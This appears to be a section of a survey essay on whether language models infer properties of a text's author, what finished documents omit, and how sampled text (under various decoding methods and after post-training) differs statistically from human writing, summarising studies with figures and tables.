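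In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied mistakes that programmers had left in real files. They gave CodeGen the beginnings of 100,000 Python files and had it write the next function, then checked the results with a program that finds errors in code without running it. When the human-written part used a name that was never defined, 26% of the model's functions had the same kind of error, compared with about 3% otherwise. For one rare formatting slip, the rate was more than 200 times as high when the file already contained it.

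CodeGen clearly responded to something in these files, but it could have copied the mistakes without inferring anything about the programmer. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model learned the mistakes from the context, as it would learn any other pattern. They counted only repetitions of the *same* type of error, which fit copying and author inference equally well. Other types of error could help distinguish the two explanations. If a model infers that a programmer is careless, an unused variable early in the file should also make undefined names more likely, even though there is no undefined name to copy.

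A model can also reproduce bugs when the prompt contains none. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 bugs from the history of open-source Java projects and gave seven models only the code before each faulty line. GPT-4o reproduced the faulty line exactly in 27.8% of cases and the later correction in 27.7%. Across all seven models, 44% of the bugs the models wrote were exact copies of the old ones according to the paper's abstract, or 40% according to the counts in its results table.

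The most likely reason is that the models had memorised these well-known projects. Exact copies made up 83% of GPT-4o's buggy lines in this test, but only 21% in a second test with bugs from 2021 to 2023, which were less likely to be in its training data. Such copying literally imitates particular programmers, but it isn't evidence that a bad prompt makes a model write badly.

Later coding assistants also repeat mistakes from their context. The cleanest test uses commented-out code, which stays in the file but doesn't run, so a bug in it doesn't make the remaining task any harder. For *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed faulty passages from 1,000 real Python files and put them back nearby as comments. They then had GitHub Copilot and Cursor, running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fill the gaps. The assistants produced more faults than they did with no comment or with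 a random piece of commented-out code. Telling them to ignore the faulty code reduced the faults by at most 22%.

The assistants still produced faults after the researchers deleted the second half of the passage, so they didn't need to copy all of it. But the researchers checked whether the *original* fault came back, and the comment contained a nearly complete answer to the task, which the assistants could reuse without inferring anything about its author.

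Mistakes can also mislead a model when its task is to change existing code. In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), GPT-4o passed 53.2% of tests when the code it was adapting contained bugs, compared with 68.7% when it completed the code without them. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 71.1% to 53.2%. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a conversation in which the mistakes were the model's own. GPT-4 introduced a new bug while fixing an old one, then produced three more faulty repairs before the user gave up and asked for a summary to start a new chat with. This is a single anecdote, and the bug may just have been hard to fix.

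All of these assistants use models from 2023 or 2024, which are much worse at programming than 2026 models, so the size of the effect may have changed a lot.

Poor instructions can also lower quality by failing to make clear what is wanted. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) made the descriptions of programming tasks ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and found that models wrote correct code much less often. A good programmer would also struggle with a description that leaves out what the program should do.

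Together, the code studies show that bad context often leads to bad code, but they give little reason to think that models infer that the programmer is unskilled. A better experiment would change only the signs of skill. Researchers could add spelling mistakes and clumsy variable names to working code, without removing information or adding bugs that the model could copy, and then measure whether the model makes more errors of unrelated kinds.

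### Truthfulness as a trait of the author

A model might also infer whether a writer tends to tell the truth. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the test *TruthfulQA* from 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording.

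We would expect this if larger models predict popular errors more accurately. However, the questions weren't a neutral sample, because the researchers had dropped many that GPT-3 answered correctly. The models are also from 2021, and the trend with size may not hold for assistants that have since had extensive post-training. The test also doesn't show that a model has identified a type of author, since it could have learned only that a certain false sentence is common.

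In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group together the kinds of writers who tend to be accurate, such as those who write encyclopedias and scientific articles, and use features of the text to recognise when such a writer is speaking. They reported that a probe of a model's internal state could predict, before the model began to answer, whether its answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning a model on true answers about some topics also made it more truthful about others.

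The improvement on new topics is the kind of evidence the code studies lack, because the model can't be repeating a fact it has just read. It might still have learned to imitate something simpler than a truthful author, such as a cautious style of answering, which would help on questions that invite a popular myth.

Joshi and colleagues therefore also trained models on arithmetic by invented authors, where they could control who was right about what. The models carried truthfulness over to new cases only when the same authors tended to be right about different things. This makes sense if a model is inferring authors, because when somebody's accuracy in history doesn't predict their accuracy in medicine, there is no general truthfulness to infer.

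### Labels in the training text

If the quality of the output depends on what the model infers about the source, developers can label the source so that the model doesn't have to infer it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used automatic scoring to divide training text into good and bad segments, and put a matching marker before each one. They did this for offensive language, personal information and Python code that broke style rules. After training, they started each new text with the "good" marker. This reduced unwanted content by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining.

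Under this method, the model still learns from the bad text, which a filter would remove. It can learn facts and grammar from an abusive post while learning to associate the abuse with the "bad" marker. But the method depends on the scoring program, and anyone who can insert the "bad" marker can use it to request bad text. The models in these experiments were also small.

Labels can be as simple as a web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the source website's address before each document for most of pretraining, then finished without addresses so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on standard tests as one trained the usual way on 50% more data. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address reduced harmful output, and using an invented address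 that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to common-knowledge questions.

No documents came from the invented address, so the model must have responded to what the name suggests. This is closer to inferring a kind of source than to remembering one. But the saving in data may have a different cause, because addresses also reveal a page's topic and format, which may help a model learn even if it doesn't use the address to infer quality.

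### Telling a model that it is an expert

Users often try something similar by opening a prompt with "you are an expert". Zheng, Pei and colleagues, in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with several families of models and found that adding a role generally didn't improve accuracy. The best role for a particular question sometimes helped, but they couldn't reliably predict which one it would be.

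*Playing Pretend* (2025), by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, tested six later models on difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science, engineering and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject made no significant difference to its score, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved. Telling a model that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler generally lowered its score.

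Karvonen's chess model showed a similar imbalance in normal games, where subtracting skill did great damage and adding it had almost no effect. Post-training already teaches an assistant to answer as a knowledgeable writer would, so the word "expert" may add no information. It also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. A well-trained assistant should follow an instruction to play a child, so the lower scores in that role don't prove that it is inferring an author as it learned to do in pretraining. Base models would make a better test, since nobody has trained them to follow instructions or to sound like an expert by default.

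## What do finished documents leave out?

A model can learn about an author only from what she put on the page, and a finished document usually omits much of what shaped it. This includes her drafts and deletions, the sources she read, the calculations she tried, what she could see while writing, why she was writing, and anything she left unsaid because her readers already knew it. She could use all of this to choose her next word, while a model in pretraining has only the preceding words to predict it from.

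### Five papers, keystroke by keystroke

*ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded how ten computer science graduate students at an American university wrote five papers. Over four months, a browser extension logged the students' edits in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. Annotators then labelled each of the 61,504 edits with one of 15 intentions, such as generating an idea or improving clarity.

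The students added 118,960 words and deleted 62,679, or roughly one for every two they added. Deletions ranged from 30% of the words added in one paper to 68% in another. Some deleted words probably moved elsewhere in the paper, but many must have been wording or ideas the students gave up.

The students also didn't write from beginning to end. In 57% of working sessions, they switched between at least three intentions. About a tenth of the edits were planning, including notes in comment lines that don't appear in the typeset paper. In one example, an edit changes a correlation from 0.78 to 0.68. A reader of the finished paper would see only 0.68, and even the keystroke log doesn't show whether the student had found a bug, rerun the analysis or mistyped the number. Le and colleagues note that their log also doesn't capture outlines made in other programs or ideas worked out away from the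 computer.

They then tested whether models could infer the writing process from the text. GPT-5, a 2025 model, received the text before an edit and predicted the writer's next intention. It had an F1 score of 0.41, weighted by how common each intention was. A program that always predicted "text production", the label for 57% of all edits, would score about 0.42. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, scored 0.64 after training on 80% of the data.

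The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5, which had no examples showing how common each label was. The task is also hard for people, since agreement among the annotators was only 0.71, even though they could see what the writer did next. Still, BERT's score suggests that an unfinished text contains clues to the writer's next step, and that a model can learn to use them from examples of writing in progress, which are rare in ordinary corpora.

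In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the keystroke data and had it revise abstracts over 100 rounds. The trained model alternated between drafting and revising more like a person than the original model did, but three human judges found its text less fluent and less coherent.

### Averaging over what the model can't see

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, describes mathematically what a predictor can do about causes that are missing from the text. Let $z$ stand for all the circumstances that affect the next token $x$ but are not in the text so far, such as facts, goals and physical surroundings. The best prediction from the text alone is

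$$P(x \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{text})\,P(x \mid \text{text}, z)$$

This has the same form as the formula for author inference, with circumstances $z$ in place of author types. The author acted on one particular $z$, but the model has to average over every $z$ that fits the text.

The averaging does no harm when the text is *sufficient*, which means that for someone who knows the text, the circumstances provide no further information about the next token. The conditional mutual information measures how far a text falls short of this:

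$$I(X;Z \mid \text{text}) = H(X \mid \text{text}) - H(X \mid \text{text}, Z)$$

The first entropy on the right is the lowest expected log loss for a predictor that has only the text, and the second is the lowest for one that also knows the circumstances. Suppose a paper breaks off just before reporting a correlation, and the text makes 100 values equally likely. As with the dice rolls, the best text-only predictor still has an expected loss on that number, here $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The student with the result on her screen would have a loss of zero.

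Corielli shows that a predictor that lacks information can be confident and wrong. In a simplified version of his example, half of all documents alternate strictly between 0 and 1, and the other half record coin flips. A document begins 010101. An alternating document that starts with 0 always begins this way, but coin flips alternate for five steps in a row only one time in 32. The probability that the document is alternating is therefore 32/33, or 97%, and the best prediction is a 98.5% chance that the next digit is 0. If the document actually records coin flips, the right probability is 50%.

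Corielli calls this "false authority". More training can't remove it, because the predictor already makes the best possible use of the text. The prediction is still right on average. 98.5% of documents that begin 010101 continue with 0, and a person who had seen only those six symbols should make the same prediction. The problem comes when someone relies on the prediction in a particular case where the circumstances are unusual and the text doesn't show it.

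Information from outside the text, such as a search result or a human reviewer's comment, can help if it is reliable enough. In Corielli's example, the predictor gives the alternating pattern a probability of 97%. If a source then reports "coin flips", that becomes the more likely explanation only if the source is right more than 97% of the time. If the source is right 90% of the time, the predictor should still give the alternating pattern a probability of 78%. A model must also have learned to treat the source as evidence.

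Writers also lose information when they summarise data. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) bases its argument on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a description cannot recover information about the data that the description left out. If an insurance analyst sums up a table of claims in one sentence, many different tables fit that sentence, and no model can tell from it which one the analyst had. The paper accepts that putting the table itself in the prompt helps, but argues that the model would still approach the table with habits learned from prose. This is only partly true, because corpora also contain many tables and logs.

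### Meaning that the words don't settle

A speaker's intention is another thing that may not be in the text. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell calculate how often anyone could recover it from the words alone. In their model, a speaker in a context $C$ intends a meaning $M$ and produces an utterance $U$, and a listener tries to infer $M$. The context includes everything except the utterance, even the earlier conversation. They assume that speaker and listener share the same context, that communication consists of a single message in one direction, and that listeners usually understand. The uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning then has two parts:

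$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first term on the right is what remains uncertain even to a listener who knows the context, and it is small if people usually understand each other. The other term is the part that only the context can resolve. If there are $K$ possible meanings, the probability $p$ of recovering the right one from the utterance alone satisfies

$$p \;\le\; 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(K-1)}$$

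where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The bound applies to any system that has only the utterance, including a perfect learner with unlimited training text. With 12 possible meanings, for instance, about half a bit of uncertainty limits accuracy to roughly 94%. A second theorem covers continuous meanings such as colours, where an answer counts as right if it is close enough.

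Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on Mandarin, in which speakers often drop pronouns. After dinner, someone might ask "have chewing gum?", and the listener understands "do *you* have chewing gum?" The researchers took about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which lacked the pronoun, and trained a classifier to recover it from the internal states of six language models. They estimated a ceiling on accuracy of about 94%. Using the pronoun when it was present and defaulting to "I" when it was missing gave the right answer 85% of the time, and the classifier did little better.

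These results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that the theorem's limit constrained the models, because the models stayed well below the ceiling. Assuming that the simple rule gets every explicit pronoun right, it recovers about a quarter of the dropped ones, while a system at the ceiling would recover about 70%. Larger models might do better than these, which had between 2 and 14 billion parameters. The models also received each line by itself, whereas in pretraining a model can usually read the preceding lines, which count as context here and often show who is talking to whom.

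The researchers also used records of a game in which two people see the same three colour chips and one describes a target chip to the other. They kept 38,975 rounds in which the partner chose the right chip. The speakers gave as much detail as their partners needed, which was often too little for somebody who couldn't see the chips. "Darkish red" might be enough when the other chips are blue and green, but it doesn't specify the exact shade.

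The theorem limits how well a model can infer what one speaker meant on one occasion. It doesn't prevent a model from learning which meanings are possible and how likely each one is. *I Predict Therefore I Am* argues that, under certain conditions, next-token prediction leads a model to approximately represent the log probabilities of the hidden concepts behind a text. The two results are compatible because, as in the Canberra example, a model can have the probabilities exactly right and still be unable to infer what one person meant.

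### What goes without saying

People tend to mention unusual things more often than obvious ones, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme documented it in 2013 by counting phrases in text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) points out that writers rarely mention that grass is green, and that news reports cover plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

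Suppose 99% of the bananas people write about are yellow and 1% are green. Writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and half of the green ones. 10,000 descriptions would then include 99 mentions of yellow bananas and 50 of green ones. Anyone who used these mentions to estimate how many bananas are green would conclude that about a third are.

A model can still imitate writers well when their documents leave things out. People describing breakfast usually write "a banana", so a good predictor should rarely add "yellow". The predictions mislead only if someone treats them as direct estimates of how the world is. To represent the world accurately as well, a model would have to learn what writers tend to leave out and correct for it.

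*The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared people's judgements about the colours of objects with colour mentions in large text corpora. By most measures, the two matched less well for objects with one typical colour than for objects with several, as one would expect if people don't bother to state the obvious. Studies before 2022 had repeatedly found that small models such as GPT-2 made this reporting bias worse. But *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 judged typical colours far better and came closer to human answers.

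A likely explanation is that the obvious is sometimes stated, in dictionaries, children's books and comparisons like "as yellow as a banana", and that larger models make better use of these rare statements. This doesn't help with facts that nobody writes down. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes that models only partly overcome reporting bias. It also cites research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the incomplete way sighted people talk about them. So the gap is in the language, and it also affects people who depend on language for the information.

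*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* studies a similar problem in the captions used to train models on images. Adding captions in more languages covers more of what speakers notice, but not information that everyone omits. The paper examines whether caption writers need explicit instructions to include that information. For text, according to the paper, large collections of common-sense statements created for this purpose supply much of what ordinary writing lacks.

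### Process that does reach the page

Many documents do record part of how someone arrived at a result. In a forum thread, a programmer may post a failed attempt, receive a correction and report that it worked. Code repositories store successive versions of a program, mathematics sites publish worked solutions, and interview transcripts can preserve hesitations and changes of mind. A model can learn from such documents how people notice and fix mistakes. Base models probably also learned from them much of the step-by-step reasoning that Christiano proposed to test.

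Each kind of document still leaves a lot out. A forum post doesn't include its earlier drafts, and there may have been several. A repository shows the program before and after a change, but not what the programmer tried in between. Le and colleagues make the same criticism of datasets that compare finished versions of papers. People who write up a worked solution usually know the answer already and include only the steps that lead to it. Even a good transcript leaves out what the speakers saw and what they decided not to say.

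Chess games are an extreme case. The records that Karvonen used to train his models contain every move played, in order, but not the moves the players considered and rejected.

### Writing the thoughts back in

One way to estimate how much learners lose when documents omit the thinking behind them is to add some of it and see how much a model improves. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, did this with 480 million tokens from FineMath, a collection of web pages with a lot of mathematical reasoning. They cut the pages into passages of about eight sentences and had GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each one. For example, when a statistics tutorial said that the data must first be centred on zero, GPT-4o-mini explained what would go wrong otherwise.

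The researchers then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They placed the thoughts randomly before or after the passage they belonged to. The model learned to think and then write when the thoughts came first, and to infer thoughts from a finished text when the passage came first.

The table compares this with four other ways of using the same training budget of 8 billion tokens. It shows the percentage of correct answers on competition problems (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and exam questions in science and mathematics (MMLU-STEM).

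| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion different tokens of FineMath | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Original pages with separate thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

Adding thoughts helped more than adding 16 times as much new text from the same source. FineMath consists of pages selected for containing reasoning, so this result suggests that even documents that include reasoning leave out steps a model could learn from.

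However, GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than TinyLlama, so its thoughts may have helped by passing on knowledge that the original authors never used. Paraphrases with added reasoning account for about 14 of the 20 points gained on MATH compared with repeating the same pages. The other six points seem to come from keeping the thoughts separate from the text and next to the passages they explain. When the researchers mixed thoughts and unrelated passages as ordinary text, the MATH score fell to 22.4%.

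Ruan and colleagues therefore also had the small model write its own thoughts, after an initial round of training on ones from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage it produced four candidates, and the researchers' program chose one at random with probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{P(\text{thought},\ \text{passage})}{Q(\text{thought} \mid \text{passage})}$$

$P$ is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the passage, and $Q$ is the probability with which it proposed the thought after reading the passage. The weight favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage easier to predict. The researchers retrained the model on its own thoughts, and the new model wrote better thoughts. Results improved for at least three rounds of retraining, so the benefit didn't come only from copying a stronger model, although the process needed a stronger model to get started.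 The experiments covered only mathematics and a very small model.

Quiet-STaR (Zelikman et al., 2024) uses reinforcement learning toward a related goal. Ruan and colleagues describe it as training a model to produce "thought tokens" on pretraining text to improve its reasoning.

### Whose thoughts are they?

Ruan and colleagues describe the thoughts GPT-4o-mini generates as a "proxy for human ground-truth thoughts". But their tests measure whether these thoughts help a model predict text and solve problems, and a thought can help with both even if the text's author never had it.

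In one of their sample problems, two consecutive square numbers differ by 35, and the task is to find the larger one. The model's thoughts use algebra. The difference between $(n+1)^2$ and $n^2$ is $2n+1$, so $n$ is 17 and the answer is $18^2$, or 324. A person might instead know that consecutive squares differ by the sum of their roots and see that 35 is 17 + 18. Someone else might try one square after another. If all three write only "324", the page doesn't show which method each one used. Any of the three methods would help a model predict the answer, so the weight $w$ can't show which one the writer used either.

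Sometimes a text provides good evidence of what its author was thinking. Ruan and colleagues suggest that when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called GPT-4 "humanity's butterfly", he was thinking of how the model learned from human-generated data. The rest of his remark supports this, because it compares the nutrients that caterpillars extract with the understanding that people have extracted from the world. But when the text supports a reconstruction of the author's thinking this well, the reconstruction adds little. It can add more when the text reveals less, but it is then also more likely to be wrong about the author.

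The generated thoughts also cover only part of what is missing, because the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for background knowledge and reasoning, but not for what the author saw, what she hoped to achieve or which sentences she deleted. They describe the thoughts as "consistent and clean", whereas the students in *ScholaWrite* constantly switched between tasks. A model trained on these thoughts may learn to reason well without learning how the original writers reasoned.

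Checking this would require records of what authors were thinking. Le and colleagues propose combining keystroke logs, screen recordings and sessions in which writers think aloud. Researchers could then have a model infer the author's thoughts from each finished text and test whether the inferred thoughts match that author's recorded thoughts better than those of another writer on the same topic.

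## Is text sampled from a model distributed like human writing?

Researchers rarely have records of what authors were thinking, but they have plenty of human-written text to compare with text sampled from a model. This comparison tests distribution matching, which only requires that each kind of text occur as often in the model's output as in human writing.

In theory, text sampled from a perfect predictor is distributed exactly like human writing. If a model gives every token exactly the probability with which it follows the preceding text in human writing, drawing one token after another produces every document as often as people do. Aboulalaâ stresses that this involves no approximation, even though each draw concerns only one token. The samples would include misspellings, spam and contradictions at their usual rates, and no detector could do better than guess which texts were human. This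 holds only if sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

### How small errors add up

Real predictors diverge somewhat from human text. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). This is tiny compared with a typical loss of two or three nats per token, but the divergence adds up across tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a total divergence of 10 nats.

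Imagine an ideal detector that knows both the human distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$. For each text $x$, it calculates how much more likely people are to write it than the model is to produce it. Averaged over human texts, the logarithm of this ratio is the divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right] = D(P\,\|\,Q) = 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

If the detector starts from even odds, after 1,000 tokens it typically reaches odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, that a person wrote the text. After 100 tokens, the odds are only about 2.7 to 1. Individual texts vary around these figures, and if the model's errors are small and evenly spread, about one human text in 80 would still look more like the model's work after 1,000 tokens.

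Nobody can build this detector because nobody knows $P$, but it shows that a model can predict almost perfectly and still produce long texts that are distinguishable in principle from human writing.

Small errors can also ruin the samples. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose output matches human text, except that at every token it has a small chance of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is one in a thousand, the divergence on human text is at most about 0.001 nats per token. Yet 63% of 1,000-token samples contain the switch, and on average more than a third of a sample's tokens are gibberish. This fault barely affects the training loss, which is computed on human text, where the switch never happens.

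Braverman and colleagues then looked for such a drift in real models. A model's perplexity on a text is the exponential of its average log loss. A perplexity of 24 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 24 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would be as uncertain on its own samples as on human text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on newspaper articles. It then continued such texts by plain sampling, more than 500 times, and after 700 tokens its uncertainty corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2. Three other models drifted in the same direction, though one rose only from 28.1 to 34.7.

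GPT-2's training text came from the whole web, so some of its samples may have shifted from news to less predictable genres, which would exaggerate the drift. But the direction of the drift is clear, and the drift comes from the trained network rather than from a sampling setting. Good prediction doesn't require the drift. The researchers adjusted an LSTM to account for how uncertain its next prediction would be after each candidate word. This lowered the perplexity of its long samples by almost 20 points, and they proved that the ideal version of the adjustment can't make a model's predictions of human text worse.

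### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Developers usually change the probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

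In the Canberra example, suppose a slightly faulty model gives Perth 3% and spreads another 2% over a thousand irrelevant tokens.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Perth | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sampling | 76% | 19% | 3% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Top-k with k = 3 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 0 |
| Nucleus with p = 0.9 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
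| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this case, nucleus sampling happens to correct the model's error exactly. A low temperature also removes the irrelevant tokens, but it reduces Sydney's share of the sampled answers from 20% to 6%. If 3% of writers actually said Perth, nucleus sampling would remove that answer too.

Cutting off unlikely tokens helps because a mistake stays in the text and affects everything that follows. In an illustration by Aboulalaâ, implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step. A 500-token text would then contain 15 of them on average, and almost certainly at least one.

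Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token is one that could occur at that point in human text. They also examined one known source of error in a model's probabilities, which is that the network calculates scores for tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand numbers, so it can't represent every possible set of probabilities. A threshold strict enough to exclude every impossible token may also exclude rare words that people do use, and the guarantee doesn't cover that mistake.

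The right number of candidates to keep depends on the text. Three is too many after "The capital of France is" and far too few after "The story begins with". Top-k sampling keeps the same number in both cases, while nucleus sampling keeps more when the model is less certain. According to Aboulalaâ, nucleus sampling, typically combined with temperature, has become the default in deployed chat systems. Most people therefore see text that doesn't follow the distribution the model learned, even without the effects of post-training.

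### Why the most probable text isn't typical

Human writing contains many words that weren't the most likely choice at that point, so the text to which a good model assigns the highest probability isn't the most human-like. Aboulalaâ explains this with a biased coin. If a coin lands on heads 90% of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical series contains about ten tails.

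Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured this difference in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. One was beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once to find a highly probable one. The table shows GPT-2 Large's perplexity on the continuations and the share that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

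| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k with k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k with k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus with p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produce text that is far too predictable, partly because they fall into loops. Each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less probable partly because people avoid stating the obvious. They doubt that larger models trained on the same loss would solve the problem. However, even a perfect predictor's most probable text would be unlike what a typical writer produces, so bland output from beam search doesn't by itself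 show that a model learned the wrong distribution.

The plain sampling result is better evidence of errors in the network. If GPT-2 Large had matched human text, its samples would have had a perplexity close to 12.38 instead of 22.73. Plain sampling did match the human rate of loops and the general pattern of word frequencies, though it used rare words slightly too often. Nucleus sampling came much closer to the human perplexity, partly because the researchers chose $p$ after trying many values.

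### Other measurements of base models

*Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) made a more detailed comparison, using models trained on English Wikipedia. It compared a million samples from each model with a million human texts that the models hadn't seen. The table gives the largest distance between the two cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a distance of 0.03 for length means that the shares of model and human texts below any given length differ by at most three percentage points.

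| Model and sampling method | Length | Share of function words | Share of numbers and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, plain | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.081 |
| Transformer, nucleus | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Transformer, beam | 0.481 | 0.323 | 0.205 |
| LSTM, plain | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
| Table of three-word sequences, plain | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.044 |

With plain or nucleus sampling, the transformer matched people closely on all three measures. The LSTM matched them better, although its perplexity on human text was twice as high (49 compared with 24). The table of three-word sequences produced the worst text, but it matched people better than the transformer did on numbers and punctuation. A mismatch in these statistics can therefore show that a model's text isn't human, but a close match is weak evidence that the model imitates people well.

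On one measurement, the rate at which new words appear, model text became less like human text as it got longer. People keep introducing new words as a text goes on, at a gradually falling rate. Transformers with nucleus sampling followed this pattern most closely, but their long texts had too few new words, which is consistent with other reports that their output becomes repetitive.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed MAUVE, a single score meant to measure how closely the overall distribution of generated text matches that of human text. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style. It then sorts human and generated texts together into 500 clusters and compares how the two groups are spread over them. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical, and it falls if the model writes things people wouldn't or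 fails to write things they would.

On continuations of web pages of up to 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 XL scored 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with plain sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.88 with nucleus sampling, so larger models came closer to human text. Longer texts scored lower, as we would expect from the accumulation of divergence.

The scale of MAUVE scores depends on a constant that the researchers chose, so a score of 0.94 doesn't mean that the text is 94% human. Sorting texts into 500 clusters also hides many differences that an ideal detector could use. But MAUVE can detect differences that perplexity misses. Pillutla and colleagues generated texts that began with random tokens and continued with tokens chosen to bring the perplexity to the human level. The perplexity of these texts almost matched that of human writing, but their MAUVE score was only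 0.06.

All of these base models are from 2021 or earlier and have at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Current base models predict text much better, so they should diverge less from human writing per token, but they also produce much longer texts, over which the divergence can accumulate.

### What post-training changes

Comparing a base model with post-trained versions of it can show how post-training changes the distribution of its text. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions. Tulu-SFT was only fine-tuned on examples, Tulu-DPO was trained on preferences between answers, and Tulu-Full combined both methods with reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

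The researchers asked each version for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were fairly even, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained versions chose 7 much more often, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. Adjusting the temperature didn't remove this narrowing, so sampling settings alone don't explain it.

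The versions also differed when asked for ten numbers in a row. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one series in 650 has none. The base models most often produced series with three repeats, whereas every post-trained version most often produced series with none.

Randomness also matters in games against an opponent who can predict your moves. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and a hiding game with seven places against a program that had access to the models' probabilities. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the larger models.

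| | Rock paper scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games, and the same was true among the smaller models. People judging a small poetry contest found the base models' poems the most original and the post-trained versions' poems more pleasant.

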